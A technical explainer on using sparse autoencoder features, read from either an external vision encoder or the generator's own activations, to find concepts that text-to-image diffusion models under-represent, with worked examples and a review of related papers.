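# Using Sparse Autoencoder Features to Diagnose Which Concepts an Image Generator Under-Represents

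## What under-representation means and how a sparse autoencoder reads an image

A text-to-image generator turns a written caption into a picture. Its developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Much of what is in those images turns up about as often in the generator's pictures, but some ordinary things go missing. For example, when Kandinsky, an open generator, is given captions about a bird feeder, it draws a string or some sort of holder, but no feeder. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, found this gap without setting out to look for bird feeders. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks another network's internal numbers into a long list of features, many of which match something a person can recognise. They looked for features that were strong in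 real images and weak in generated ones.

Something a person can recognise is usually called a concept. Concepts include objects, but also things like a blank page or a shadow.

### Four ways for a concept to be missing

At least four different situations cause a concept to appear rarely or never in a generator's images. They all look the same to someone who only types prompts and looks at the results.

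Perhaps the training images never contained the concept. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, built this situation on purpose. They trained small generators on pictures of two coloured shapes, one partly covering the other. When they removed every picture with a red shape at the back, the prompt "a red triangle behind a green square" stopped working, even though red shapes still appeared in front. The border between absent and present turned out to be soft: accuracy held up fairly well while they thinned a concept out, then fell steeply once fewer than about 1% of the pictures contained it. (Their set had 54,000 pictures, so 1% is 540. Nobody should carry that percentage over to a training set of billions.)

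The generator may also have learned a concept that prompts fail to bring out. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, draws a poor beaker when given the prompt "an image of a beaker". Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues added a single vector to the encoded prompt, left the generator's weights unchanged, and got a better beaker from the same starting noise. They had fitted the vector to pictures of beakers, so some of the improvement may come from those pictures rather than from anything the generator had stored. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a similar gap that appeared and then closed during training. At one stage, interventions on the internal state produced new combinations of concepts that plain prompts could not yet produce. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, found the reverse in a large generator, which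 drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings but struggled to do so when the prompt included them.

A generator may also draw the concept, but less often than it appears in real images. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of teachers from earlier work. Men and women appear in nearly equal numbers among the teachers in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images, but generated teachers are heavily skewed towards one gender. Such mismatches are not typical. Teotia and colleagues scored attributes such as a bowl's material in one generator's training images and in its output, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. Flying birds were an outlier, fairly common in the training images but scarce in the output.

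Researchers measure "less often" against different baselines. Bohacek and colleagues compare generated images with the real images that the same captions came from. Sreelatha and colleagues compare an attribute with its alternatives under the same prompt, and call it a minority attribute if it is the least likely or close to it. They exclude anything with probability zero, so their definition doesn't cover concepts that the generator never draws.

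In the last kind of under-representation, a concept appears often enough but in only a few of its varieties. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, generated 720,000 images with 12 models and measured how evenly the values of each concept's attributes were spread, on a scale from 0 (every image has the same value) to 1 (all values are equally common). The best models reached 0.64. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. Real cookies are mostly round too, so a low score alone does not prove a gap between the generator and the world. Seo, Choi and colleagues, in *Exposing Blindspots*, found a more concerning example, in which prompts that name no country produce modern, US-like scenes by default.

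When a generator draws a concept in too few varieties, it can also be drawing a narrower concept too rarely. For example, it may draw enough birds but too few flying birds. This shortage shows up in a sparse autoencoder's features if one of them represents spread wings, but it may not show up if the only relevant feature represents birds in general.

Absence from the training data seems the least likely explanation for Kandinsky's failure to draw bird feeders. Kandinsky and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both trained on LAION-5B or parts of it, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 can draw a feeder. Counting pictures can't determine whether Kandinsky has learned feeders but can't be prompted to draw them.

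### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, which Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, call "the go-to method for text-to-image generation". They learn by removing noise. During training, a program takes a clean image $I_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

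$$I_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,I_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ grows, so $I_t$ changes from the clean image to pure noise. The network receives $I_t$, the step number and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

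Generation reverses this process. The model starts from static, estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Bohacek and colleagues used 50 such steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 for Kandinsky. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into vectors, which the denoising network takes in at many of its layers. This is one place where a concept can get lost. The denoising network may be able to produce the shapes and textures of a bird feeder, but if the vectors for "bird feeder" don't cause it to produce them, the prompt won't generate one.

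There is one more dial, guidance. At each step the network runs twice, with the caption and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

With $s = 1$, this is the ordinary estimate for the caption. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5, which makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. When Teotia and colleagues raised $s$ from 2 to 7.5 on one generator, its score for drawing requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315, and its score for balance among attributes that the prompt left open fell from 0.839 to 0.802. The changes are modest, but they mean that part of a shortage can come from a setting chosen by the person running the generator, even when the network's weights are unchanged.

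A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In a typical image network, the activations at a given layer form a grid, with one list of numbers for each patch of the image. Networks that take images as input but don't generate them also have activations. DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without labels, turns a picture into 261 such lists. Sreelatha and colleagues train SAEs on the generator's own activations, while Bohacek and colleagues train them on DINOv2's activations for finished images.

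### What the autoencoder does with the numbers

Take one of those lists and call it $x$. There are more recognisable things in the world than there are numbers in $x$, so concepts can't each have a number to themselves. The working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers, and that any one patch contains only a few concepts. An SAE tries to recover the mixture:

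$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = D z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offset $b$ turn $x$ into a much longer list of scores, one per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives the code $z$. Each column of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $Dz$ adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its entry in $z$, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and training lowers it over a very large number of examples. Bohacek and colleagues used 32,000 features with $k = 5$. Other versions don't fix the number of active features and instead penalize the size of the code, as *ConceptScope* (2025) does in a tool for identifying what a dataset contains.

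The limit of five active features pushes the SAE towards learning concepts, even though the loss has no term for birds or feeders. If the SAE could use all 32,000 features at once, it could rebuild $x$ in endless ways, most of them meaningless to a person. Limited to five, it does best when its directions line up with things that recur from image to image. These are often things people recognise, but this isn't guaranteed, and some features match nothing people can name.

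As a toy example, suppose the activations have only three numbers, the dictionary has four features, and $k = 2$. The image is a photograph of a feeder hanging from a string, with a small bird some way off, and its activations are $x = (0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.5)$. For simplicity, the encoder reuses the dictionary's directions (so each score is the dot product of $x$ with the feature's direction), and the offset is $-0.1$ for every feature.

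| Feature | Direction | Score | Entry in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| feeder | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| string | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| leaves | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.38 | 0 |

The rebuilt list is 0.8 times the feeder direction plus 0.4 times the string direction, which is $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0.4)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.06$, about 5% of the squared length of $x$, which is 1.10. Most of that error is the bird, which was faintly present in the activations but was dropped because $k = 2$ keeps only two features. Real SAEs lose information in the same way.

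Given the photograph's caption, a generator with Kandinsky's problem might produce a picture with a string and no feeder, whose activations are, say, $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. The same steps give the code $(0,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, so the feeder entry has dropped from 0.8 to 0. One pair of images proves very little, since captions are often vague and any single picture can leave something out. But if the same entry is lower on average in the generated images than in the photographs over thousands of pairs, the generator under-represents whatever that feature stands for. In practice a feature is identified only by a number, so somebody has to look at the images that activate it most strongly to see that it stands for feeders.

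### Why the usual scores cannot name the missing concept

The standard way to compare generated images with real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It passes both sets of images through a vision network called Inception, takes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in each set ($r$ for real, $g$ for generated), and computes

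$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2})^{1/2}\right)$$

FID gives one number for the whole set. Many different shortages could produce the same number, and the absence of a rare concept barely changes it. Suppose one real image in a thousand contains a bird feeder, no generated image does, and the sets are otherwise alike. The means of the two sets then differ by a thousandth of the distance between feeder images and the rest. FID squares this difference, so it adds only a millionth of the squared distance to the score. The covariance term shrinks at about the same rate.

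Still, the means and covariances hold more information than the final number. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from separate directions. When they compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the total. To interpret it, they looked for the best match in a list they had written of 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness and crowd density. The best match was simplicity of composition. The generated pictures were plainer and had fewer objects. Another direction matched nothing on the list, and they linked it to food only by using a second list, made from the classes of the ImageNet dataset. So this method can name concepts that contribute to FID, but only if someone has listed them beforehand. For example, it could identify bird feeders as missing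 only if "bird feeder" were on the list.

FID also seems to be a poor measure of how a concept varies across images. Rassin and colleagues measured how much the attributes of concepts differed between LAION images and images from three Stable Diffusion versions. The correlation between this difference and FID was 0.12 for one version and zero for the other two.

CLIPScore instead measures how well an image matches its caption, using CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defines the score of an image with vector $v$ and a caption with vector $c$ as $2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0)$. The score for a whole set is the average over its pairs. CLIPScore can detect missing objects. In a test where one noun in a true caption had been swapped for a wrong one (such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle"), the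 true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. Kandinsky's pictures might therefore score noticeably low on a collection of bird-feeder captions. But somebody would first have to think of collecting those captions, and a low score doesn't identify which word the picture failed to match. The score can also miss wrong details. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes pictures that scored high even though two subjects had swapped colours, because everything in the prompt appeared somewhere in the picture. And because CLIPScore compares each picture only with its own caption, it doesn't measure how often something appears across the set, so a thousand pictures of round cookies would all match "a cookie" well even if no other shape ever appeared.

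An older approach compared the contents of real and generated images. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) labelled every pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes with one of 336 object classes and compared how much area each class covered. The generators it studied were GANs, an earlier type, and they tended to leave people, cars and fences out of church scenes entirely instead of drawing them badly.

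An SAE's dictionary allows the same comparison without a fixed list of objects. This helps because Bohacek and colleagues found many concepts that hardly anyone would have listed, such as the plain white of a document, the shadow under an animal, and the wood grain of a background. They used an archetypal SAE, a variant that ties each direction to real data, and did not specify the concepts in advance. However, the dictionary can only contain what the activations contain, so a concept that DINOv2 represents poorly will be missing from the comparison, however badly the generator draws it.

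## Choosing whose activations to decompose

An SAE can only describe the activations of the network it is applied to, so a diagnosis starts with choosing that network. It can be an external encoder (a vision network separate from the generator, such as DINOv2 or CLIP) or the generator itself, with activations recorded during image generation. The choice matters most when nothing inside the generator corresponds to the missing concept.

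### Reading finished images with an external encoder

Bohacek and colleagues treat each generator as a black box. They use one DINOv2 SAE for real and generated images, so a given feature is the same direction in both sets and for every generator. The method needs enough images from each generator but not its weights, so it also works on closed commercial generators and can compare generators that have nothing in common internally.

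The drawback is that DINOv2's activations depend only on the finished image. Kandinsky's image of a string without a feeder would give the same activations whether Kandinsky never formed a feeder or formed something like one early on and then removed it in later steps.

The same features may also describe one set better than the other. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for ImageNet photographs, then trained simple classifiers on the SAE codes. On ordinary photographs, the codes gave slightly higher accuracy than DINOv2's own activations (83.8% against 83.2%), but on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of the same classes, they gave lower accuracy (66.3% against 75.2%). If a generator's pictures look more like illustrations than the reference photographs do,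 this loss could account for part of an apparent gap.

Using an external encoder also requires choosing a layer, but not a denoising step, because the encoder processes the finished image. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers and found little feature activity in the early ones. Late layers had features for whole groups of classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

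### Inside SDXL Turbo

Decomposing the generator's own activations requires access to its weights and a choice of layer and denoising step. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a step by using SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that can generate an image in a single step.

The denoising network in both models is a U-Net. It shrinks the grid of activations in stages, processes it at its smallest size, and expands it again, with skip connections that carry information directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Eleven of its transformer blocks take in the encoded caption. Surkov and colleagues removed the contribution of each block in turn, looked at what happened to the pictures, and kept the four that mattered most: down.2.1 in the shrinking half, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the expanding half. They trained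 a separate SAE for each block, on the difference between the block's output and its input:

$$\Delta = x_{\text{out}} - x_{\text{in}}$$

The input already holds whatever earlier blocks put there, so subtracting it leaves only what this block adds.

They ran the generator on 1.5 million captions. For each block, a run gives a 16 × 16 grid with a list of 1,280 numbers at each position, so the full set has 384 million lists per block. The main dictionaries had 5,120 features and allowed between 10 and 160 to be active at once. Reconstruction improved as that number rose, and the later experiments used 160.

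The features in the four blocks were quite different. One test prompt described a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In down.2.1, the most active features matched the sloth, the tuxedo and the party decorations, and subtracting them removed things like strings of lights. The features in up.0.0 were more local and matched collars, suit buttons and an animal's lower jaw, while those in up.0.1 matched shadows, lighting and hair texture. The features in mid.0 were the hardest to interpret. They responded to places such as the bottom right of a face, and changing them had little visible effect.

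Surkov and colleagues also measured how the blocks' roles differ. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig with big eyes and a bunny with big eyes, from the same starting noise. They then found the features that differed most between the two runs and transferred them from one run to the other. When the prompts differed in colour, material, background or style, most of those features came from up.0.1. For other kinds of edit, most came from up.0.0. Surprisingly few came from down.2.1, given how strongly it affected pictures in the hand-made tests, perhaps because the paired pictures already share a composition and leave that block little to change.

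These roles suggest which blocks to search for a missing concept. A bird feeder is an object, so its features are probably in down.2.1 and up.0.0, while the plain white of a document seems more likely to be in up.0.1. An SAE trained on the wrong block could miss either concept.

The dictionaries were trained only on SDXL Turbo's one-step runs, but they also explained much of the variance in its four-step runs and in the multi-step runs of the original SDXL.

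### Inside Flux

Flux is a larger generator, with 12 billion parameters, and its denoising network is a transformer instead of a U-Net. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) concentrated on layer 18 of its "double" blocks, about halfway through the model's parameters. They used Schnell, the fast version of Flux, in one-step runs at 256 × 256 pixels. Unlike Surkov and colleagues, they decomposed the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, so their features can reflect all the earlier layers.

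When Shabalin and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on Flux's residual stream, more than 99% of its features were dead, meaning that they never became active. It still explained over 60% of the variance, because most of the variance lies along a few dozen directions and the surviving features (fewer than 1,000) were concentrated along them. The researchers therefore rotated the activations onto their principal components and rescaled each component to the same variance before training, which brought the share of dead features below 30%. Dead features matter for diagnosis because they are zero for every image and can't reveal a gap, and the reconstruction score can be good even when most features are dead.

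Shabalin and colleagues tested interpretability on a dictionary of 64,000 features with 64 active at once. A vision-language model described what the images that activated each feature most strongly had in common, then judged whether the description fitted other images. SAE features generally scored better than the network's individual neurons and about the same as features from ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from actual activations in the data. When the researchers inspected the features by hand, ITDA's tended to be colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's were more often concrete objects such as hats and faces, which favours the SAE for finding missing objects.

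Some features also affected the picture only in a suitable context. Adding an anime-style feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". So a feature's presence in layer 18 doesn't mean the generator can use it in every scene.

Surkov and colleagues also trained a Flux SAE on a layer 18, which they chose because its activations were larger than other layers' and changing them had strong effects. Their SAE has 12,288 features with 20 active, and decomposes the layer's update instead of the running total. The two dictionaries aren't interchangeable, even though both describe "layer 18 of Flux".

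### Features that change during denoising

One-step runs leave out most of what an ordinary diffusion model does. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three blocks. They could already predict roughly where objects would end up from the first-step features, when the model's output shows nothing recognisable. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 0.26 (shared area divided by total area covered). By the middle step the layout was mostly settled. Features at the last step made finer distinctions. For example, the region for "church" no longer included the doors and windows, which apparently had more specific features by then. A search for bird feeders at the first step might therefore find only that something will hang in a certain place.

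Separate dictionaries also have no features in common, so nothing directly links a feeder feature at step 1 to one at step 25. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used one SAE for all steps and adjusted its input according to the step number. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) used a single dictionary of 10,240 features across all 50 steps of SDXL and across the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues chose. The dictionary explained about 60% of the variance. As denoising went on, concept-related activity moved from down.2.1 to the later blocks. A feature that fades in one block may therefore have become active in another, so a shortage measured at a single block and step may not be a shortage in the generator.

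Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, designed an SAE to show when a feature enters the picture. They recorded the update of the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step run. The simplest approach would be to join the six lists of numbers for each grid position into one long list and train an SAE on that. But successive lists are very similar, so such an SAE uses up its features on content that is merely being carried forward. Yeung and colleagues first fitted a linear prediction of each list $a_i$ from the one before, and kept only the error:

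$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The SAE's input is then the first list together with the five errors, $(a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$. As a made-up example with one number per step, suppose a feeder appears at the third point and then fades slightly, giving the activations 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If the fitted prediction is "0.9 times the previous value", the SAE's input is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is nonzero only where the feeder first appears.

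The dictionary had 3,840 features, of which an average of 50 were active per position, and was trained on data from 50,000 generated images. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the change occurred in one of the five transitions, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the joined lists. But the dictionary reconstructed the activations themselves less well, explaining 47% of the variance instead of 58%.

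To test the timing, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points, then tried to recover the point from the codes. A classifier identified the correct point 45% of the time with the new codes and 31% with codes for the joined lists, where chance was 25%. Using only the five features that changed most, without a classifier, they recovered the correct point 60% of the time, against 25% for the joined lists. Separate SAEs for each step did better with a classifier that could use all features (63%), but that is partly because each of their features belongs to only one step, which also means these SAEs can't be used to follow one feature through a run.

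This could help show when a concept drops out. If "bird feeder" in the prompt caused an early change that later steps reversed, the codes might record both the change and its reversal. But Yeung and colleagues tested changes that did reach the picture, and on only one layer. They leave open what the features mean and whether they cause anything. The dictionary is also small, with 3,840 features to describe vectors of 7,680 numbers, so it has little room for rare objects.

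### Why a missing concept may have no feature

All of these designs run into the same logical difficulty when the purpose is to find what a generator lacks. An SAE learns a feature because the feature reduces its reconstruction error. Suppose a concept appears in a share $p$ of the patches, and each time adds its direction to the activations with strength $a$. If the directions of different concepts are at right angles, a feature for this one can reduce the average squared error by at most

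$$p\,a^2$$

Suppose feeders have strength 0.8 and appear in one patch in 1,000, while strings have strength 0.4 and appear in one patch in 20. The feeder feature saves at most 0.00064 and the string feature at most 0.008, over 12 times as much, so a small dictionary may well leave out the feeder feature. If the generator never represents feeders, $p$ is zero, the feature saves nothing, and training on the generator's runs does not push the SAE to form it.

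So a concept that is totally absent has no feature at all, not even a very weak one. But finding no feeder feature is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since the same thing happens when the dictionary is too small, the feature has died, or the researcher picked the wrong block or step.

An external encoder avoids this if its SAE trains on real images that include feeders. The SAE learns a feeder feature from those images, and that feature stays inactive on images from a generator that never draws feeders.

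A generator can represent a concept internally without ever drawing it. If prompts produce feeder-related activations but the generator never draws a feeder, an SAE trained on the generator's activations can still learn a feature for them. That feature is hard to recognise, though, because none of the pictures that activate it contains a feeder.

### Supplying a reference

A generator-side SAE therefore needs activations from somewhere other than the generator's ordinary runs. One option is to add noise to real photographs, as in training, and record the denoising network's activations as it processes them. Huang and colleagues did this with 80,000 captioned images to train their SAEs on each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a transformer-based generator, with up to 73,728 features per SAE. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an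 empty prompt. On pictures of pets, features from one layer in the network's expanding half picked out individual breeds, such as the Keeshond. Features from the middle of the network grouped animals by position in the frame, and those from a later layer responded to textures such as grass.

Neither group compared the photographs with generated images. Comparing them at equal noise levels and with the same captions would be the obvious way to measure a gap inside the generator, but it doesn't seem to have been tried. The result would need careful interpretation. With little noise, the feeder is plainly visible in the input, and a network may detect its shape without being able to generate one from a caption. At high noise levels, almost nothing of the photograph remains, so the network relies mostly on the caption. And if the network has no representation of feeders, a photograph of one will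 only activate its features for cylinders, strings and so on.

Prompts are a cheaper reference. Lei and Yao ran pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept, and scored each feature $j$ by how much its share of the total activity rose:

$$S_j = \text{average over steps of}\left(\frac{\mu_j^{+}}{\sum_k \mu_k^{+}} - \frac{\mu_j^{-}}{\sum_k \mu_k^{-}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_j^{+}$ is the feature's mean activation with the concept in the prompt and $\mu_j^{-}$ is its mean without it. They kept the ten highest-scoring features in each block. The selection wasn't very stable across random seeds. The overlap between the selected sets (shared features divided by all features in either) averaged 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten.

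Lei and Yao wanted to erase concepts that SDXL draws readily, so their results don't show how the method performs on concepts a model is missing. In Kandinsky, the features that rank highest after "bird feeder" is added to a prompt might represent only string. The method also requires someone to name the concept first, which gives up the main advantage of using an SAE.

The third possible reference is another model. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with copies that other methods had edited to stop drawing a concept, such as bicycles. They trained SAEs only on the original model and then used them, unchanged, to encode both models. The bicycle features exist because the original draws bicycles, so the edited copy can't hide the absence by having no feature. For each feature, they measured how much naming the concept raised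 its activation in the original, and what fraction of that rise survived in the copy. A fraction near zero marks a feature whose response the edit suppressed. (It doesn't prove that the concept is gone, because steering, or changing activations during generation, brought some concepts back.)

This works because the copy inherits the original's layers, and their activations still mean nearly the same thing. Kandinsky and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are separate models, so a direction in one has no counterpart at the same place in the other. A crosscoder, which is meant for such cases, is an SAE that takes in activations from two models at once and gives each feature two directions, one per model. If a feature's direction is close to zero length in one model, the feature belongs only to the other.

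So far, crosscoders come from work on language models, where they have a bias that would be a problem here. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models with different architectures and concludes that the standard training objective overestimates what they share when their activations differ a lot. It classed 18,940 features as shared and only 910 as exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy, reserving 10% of the dictionary for features whose directions must be identical in both models. These features capture what the models share and leave more room for exclusive ones. Shabalin and colleagues suggested using crosscoders to compare the two released versions of Flux, but left that for future work.

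For most diagnoses, it makes sense to start with an external encoder, because it can reveal candidate concepts that nobody has named, and then look inside the generator for a particular concept.

| Question | Activations to decompose | Reference | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts are rarer in generated images than in real ones? | External encoder's | Real images with the same captions | Yes, by Bohacek and colleagues |
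| What does a closed generator leave out? | External encoder's | Real images with the same captions | Possible, as it needs only images |
| Does naming a concept change anything inside the generator? | Generator's, at several blocks and steps | Prompts with and without the concept | Yes, by Lei and Yao, for concepts it draws |
| When does a concept enter or drop out? | Generator's, across the whole run | The same run with a different prompt | For entry only, by Yeung and colleagues |
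| Does the generator register the concept in a photograph? | Generator's | Real images with added noise | For pet breeds and other classes, by Kim and colleagues, but not to measure a gap |
| What did an edit to the generator weaken? | Both versions', with an SAE trained on the original | The original generator | Yes, by Shi and colleagues |
| What does one generator represent that an unrelated one doesn't? | Both generators', with a crosscoder | The other generator | On language models |
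| Which concepts does the generator not represent at all? | External encoder's for candidates, then the generator's | Real images, then any of the references above | Not as a combined test |

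## Training the dictionary and knowing what it leaves out

Comparing features can reveal a missing concept only if the dictionary has a feature for it. The training images, the size of the dictionary and the design of the autoencoder determine which concepts get a feature. The DINOv2 dictionary that Bohacek and colleagues trained is a good example to follow because they published both the training method and the result.

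### Training on ImageNet

The dictionary was trained on the ImageNet-1k training set, about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. DINOv2 produces 261 lists of numbers for each photograph. Of these, 256 describe patches of the picture, one summarises the whole picture, and four are "registers", spare slots that belong to no patch. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studied another DINO dictionary with about 32,000 features, linked the registers to properties of the whole scene, such as illumination and motion blur. So a gap can be in how a picture is lit as well as in what it shows.

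Each pass through the photographs gives 334 million lists, so the 50 training passes used 16.7 billion in all. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss includes a small penalty for activations that never reach the top five of the 32,000. Without such a penalty, a feature that started with low scores could stay dead, because the reconstruction error only corrects features used in the reconstruction.

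The whole run took about 24 GPU-hours on three Nvidia H100s, while generating the images for the later comparison took about 100. The dictionary therefore takes little enough compute to train again with a different seed, size or dataset, and there are reasons to vary all three.

### Building directions from real images

The random seed, a number that fixes an SAE's starting weights, ought to make little difference to what the SAE finds. In practice it makes a large one. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on the same DINOv2 activations four times and changed only the seed. To compare two dictionaries of $K$ features, they paired the features one to one in whatever way gave the highest average cosine similarity:

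$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \cos\!\left(d_j,\ d'_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

Two identical dictionaries score 1. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.54, which Fel and colleagues interpreted as roughly half the concepts reappearing when training is rerun. An average of 0.54 could also mean that nearly every feature had a mediocre match. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect. SAEs trained on language models have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds, and that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than older ReLU SAEs did.

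This complicates diagnosis. If a second run has no feeder feature, bird feeders drop off the list of gaps even though the generator hasn't changed.

Fel and colleagues offer an explanation for the instability. Each training step moves a feature's direction in two ways. One part of the step pulls it towards the data, while the other depends on where the directions already are, so some of the random start can persist. Their remedy is to build every direction out of real activations:

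$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i W_{ji} = 1$$

In the archetypal SAE, each row of $A$ is the activation of a real image patch, and each row of $D$ is the direction of one feature. The conditions on $W$ make every direction a weighted average of real activations. If the only activations were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a feature could be $(0.7,\ 0.3)$ but never $(1,\ {-1})$, because no weighted average of the two has a negative coordinate.

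Nobody could train it in this form on ImageNet. With 334 million rows in $A$ and 32,000 features, $W$ would have over ten trillion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters with K-means, a standard clustering method, and use only the average of each cluster. They also allow each direction a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_j \rVert \le \delta$$

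The rows of $C$ are the cluster averages and $\delta$ limits the correction. Bohacek and colleagues used this relaxed version. On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 features, Fel and colleagues measured the following:

| Measure | Ordinary TopK | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability across seeds | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Average distance from the nearest real activation (1 minus cosine) | 0.55 | 0.06 |
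| Similarity of the two most alike features | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Share of dead features | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Stability improves by a large amount with only a tiny loss in reconstruction. Some of that gain may come from how training starts. In the published code, the directions start as the cluster averages, so every run given the same clusters starts from the same dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues' dictionary is also 16 times larger than the ones in the table, so the 0.93 may not hold for it.

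The archetypal version also did better at separating known objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and checked whether each kind of object got its own feature. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.81 with TopK and 0.94 with the archetypal version. The test was easy in one respect, because each dictionary had exactly as many features as there were kinds of object, between 9 and 20.

One drawback is that some features are near-duplicates. A similarity of 0.97 means that at least two features point in almost the same direction, so a single gap could appear twice in the results or be split between two features.

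The clustering causes a more serious problem for this purpose. With 334 million activations and 32,000 clusters, an average cluster holds about 10,000 activations. Suppose 100 of them come from bird feeders and have strength 0.8 in the feeder direction, while the rest come from other hanging objects and have none. The cluster's average then has a feeder strength of only 0.008. If feeders are this diluted in every cluster, no weighted average of the clusters will point towards feeders, and the correction can make up only part of the difference. Fel and colleagues describe K-means as capturing the data's "most frequent patterns".

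Another of their tests suggests that strict averages of the clusters leave out some useful directions. They measured how closely each class direction in an image classifier matched its nearest feature. With 32,000 features, raising $\delta$ from 0 (strict averages) to 1 increased the average match from 0.40 to 0.56 on one network (ConvNeXt) and from 0.37 to 0.50 on another (ViT). Ordinary TopK SAEs did worse than either version, with 0.17 on ConvNeXt and 0.29 on ViT.

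### Concepts too rare to get a feature

Bohacek and colleagues trained the dictionary on ImageNet and then used it on 10,000 captioned web images from LAION. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of animals and objects, while the web also has many posters, screenshots and product shots. Bird feeders are not an ImageNet class, but ImageNet has many classes of garden birds, which people often photograph at feeders, so the dictionary presumably learned its feeder feature from those photographs. A concept that is common on the web but doesn't appear alongside an ImageNet class may have no feature in the dictionary.

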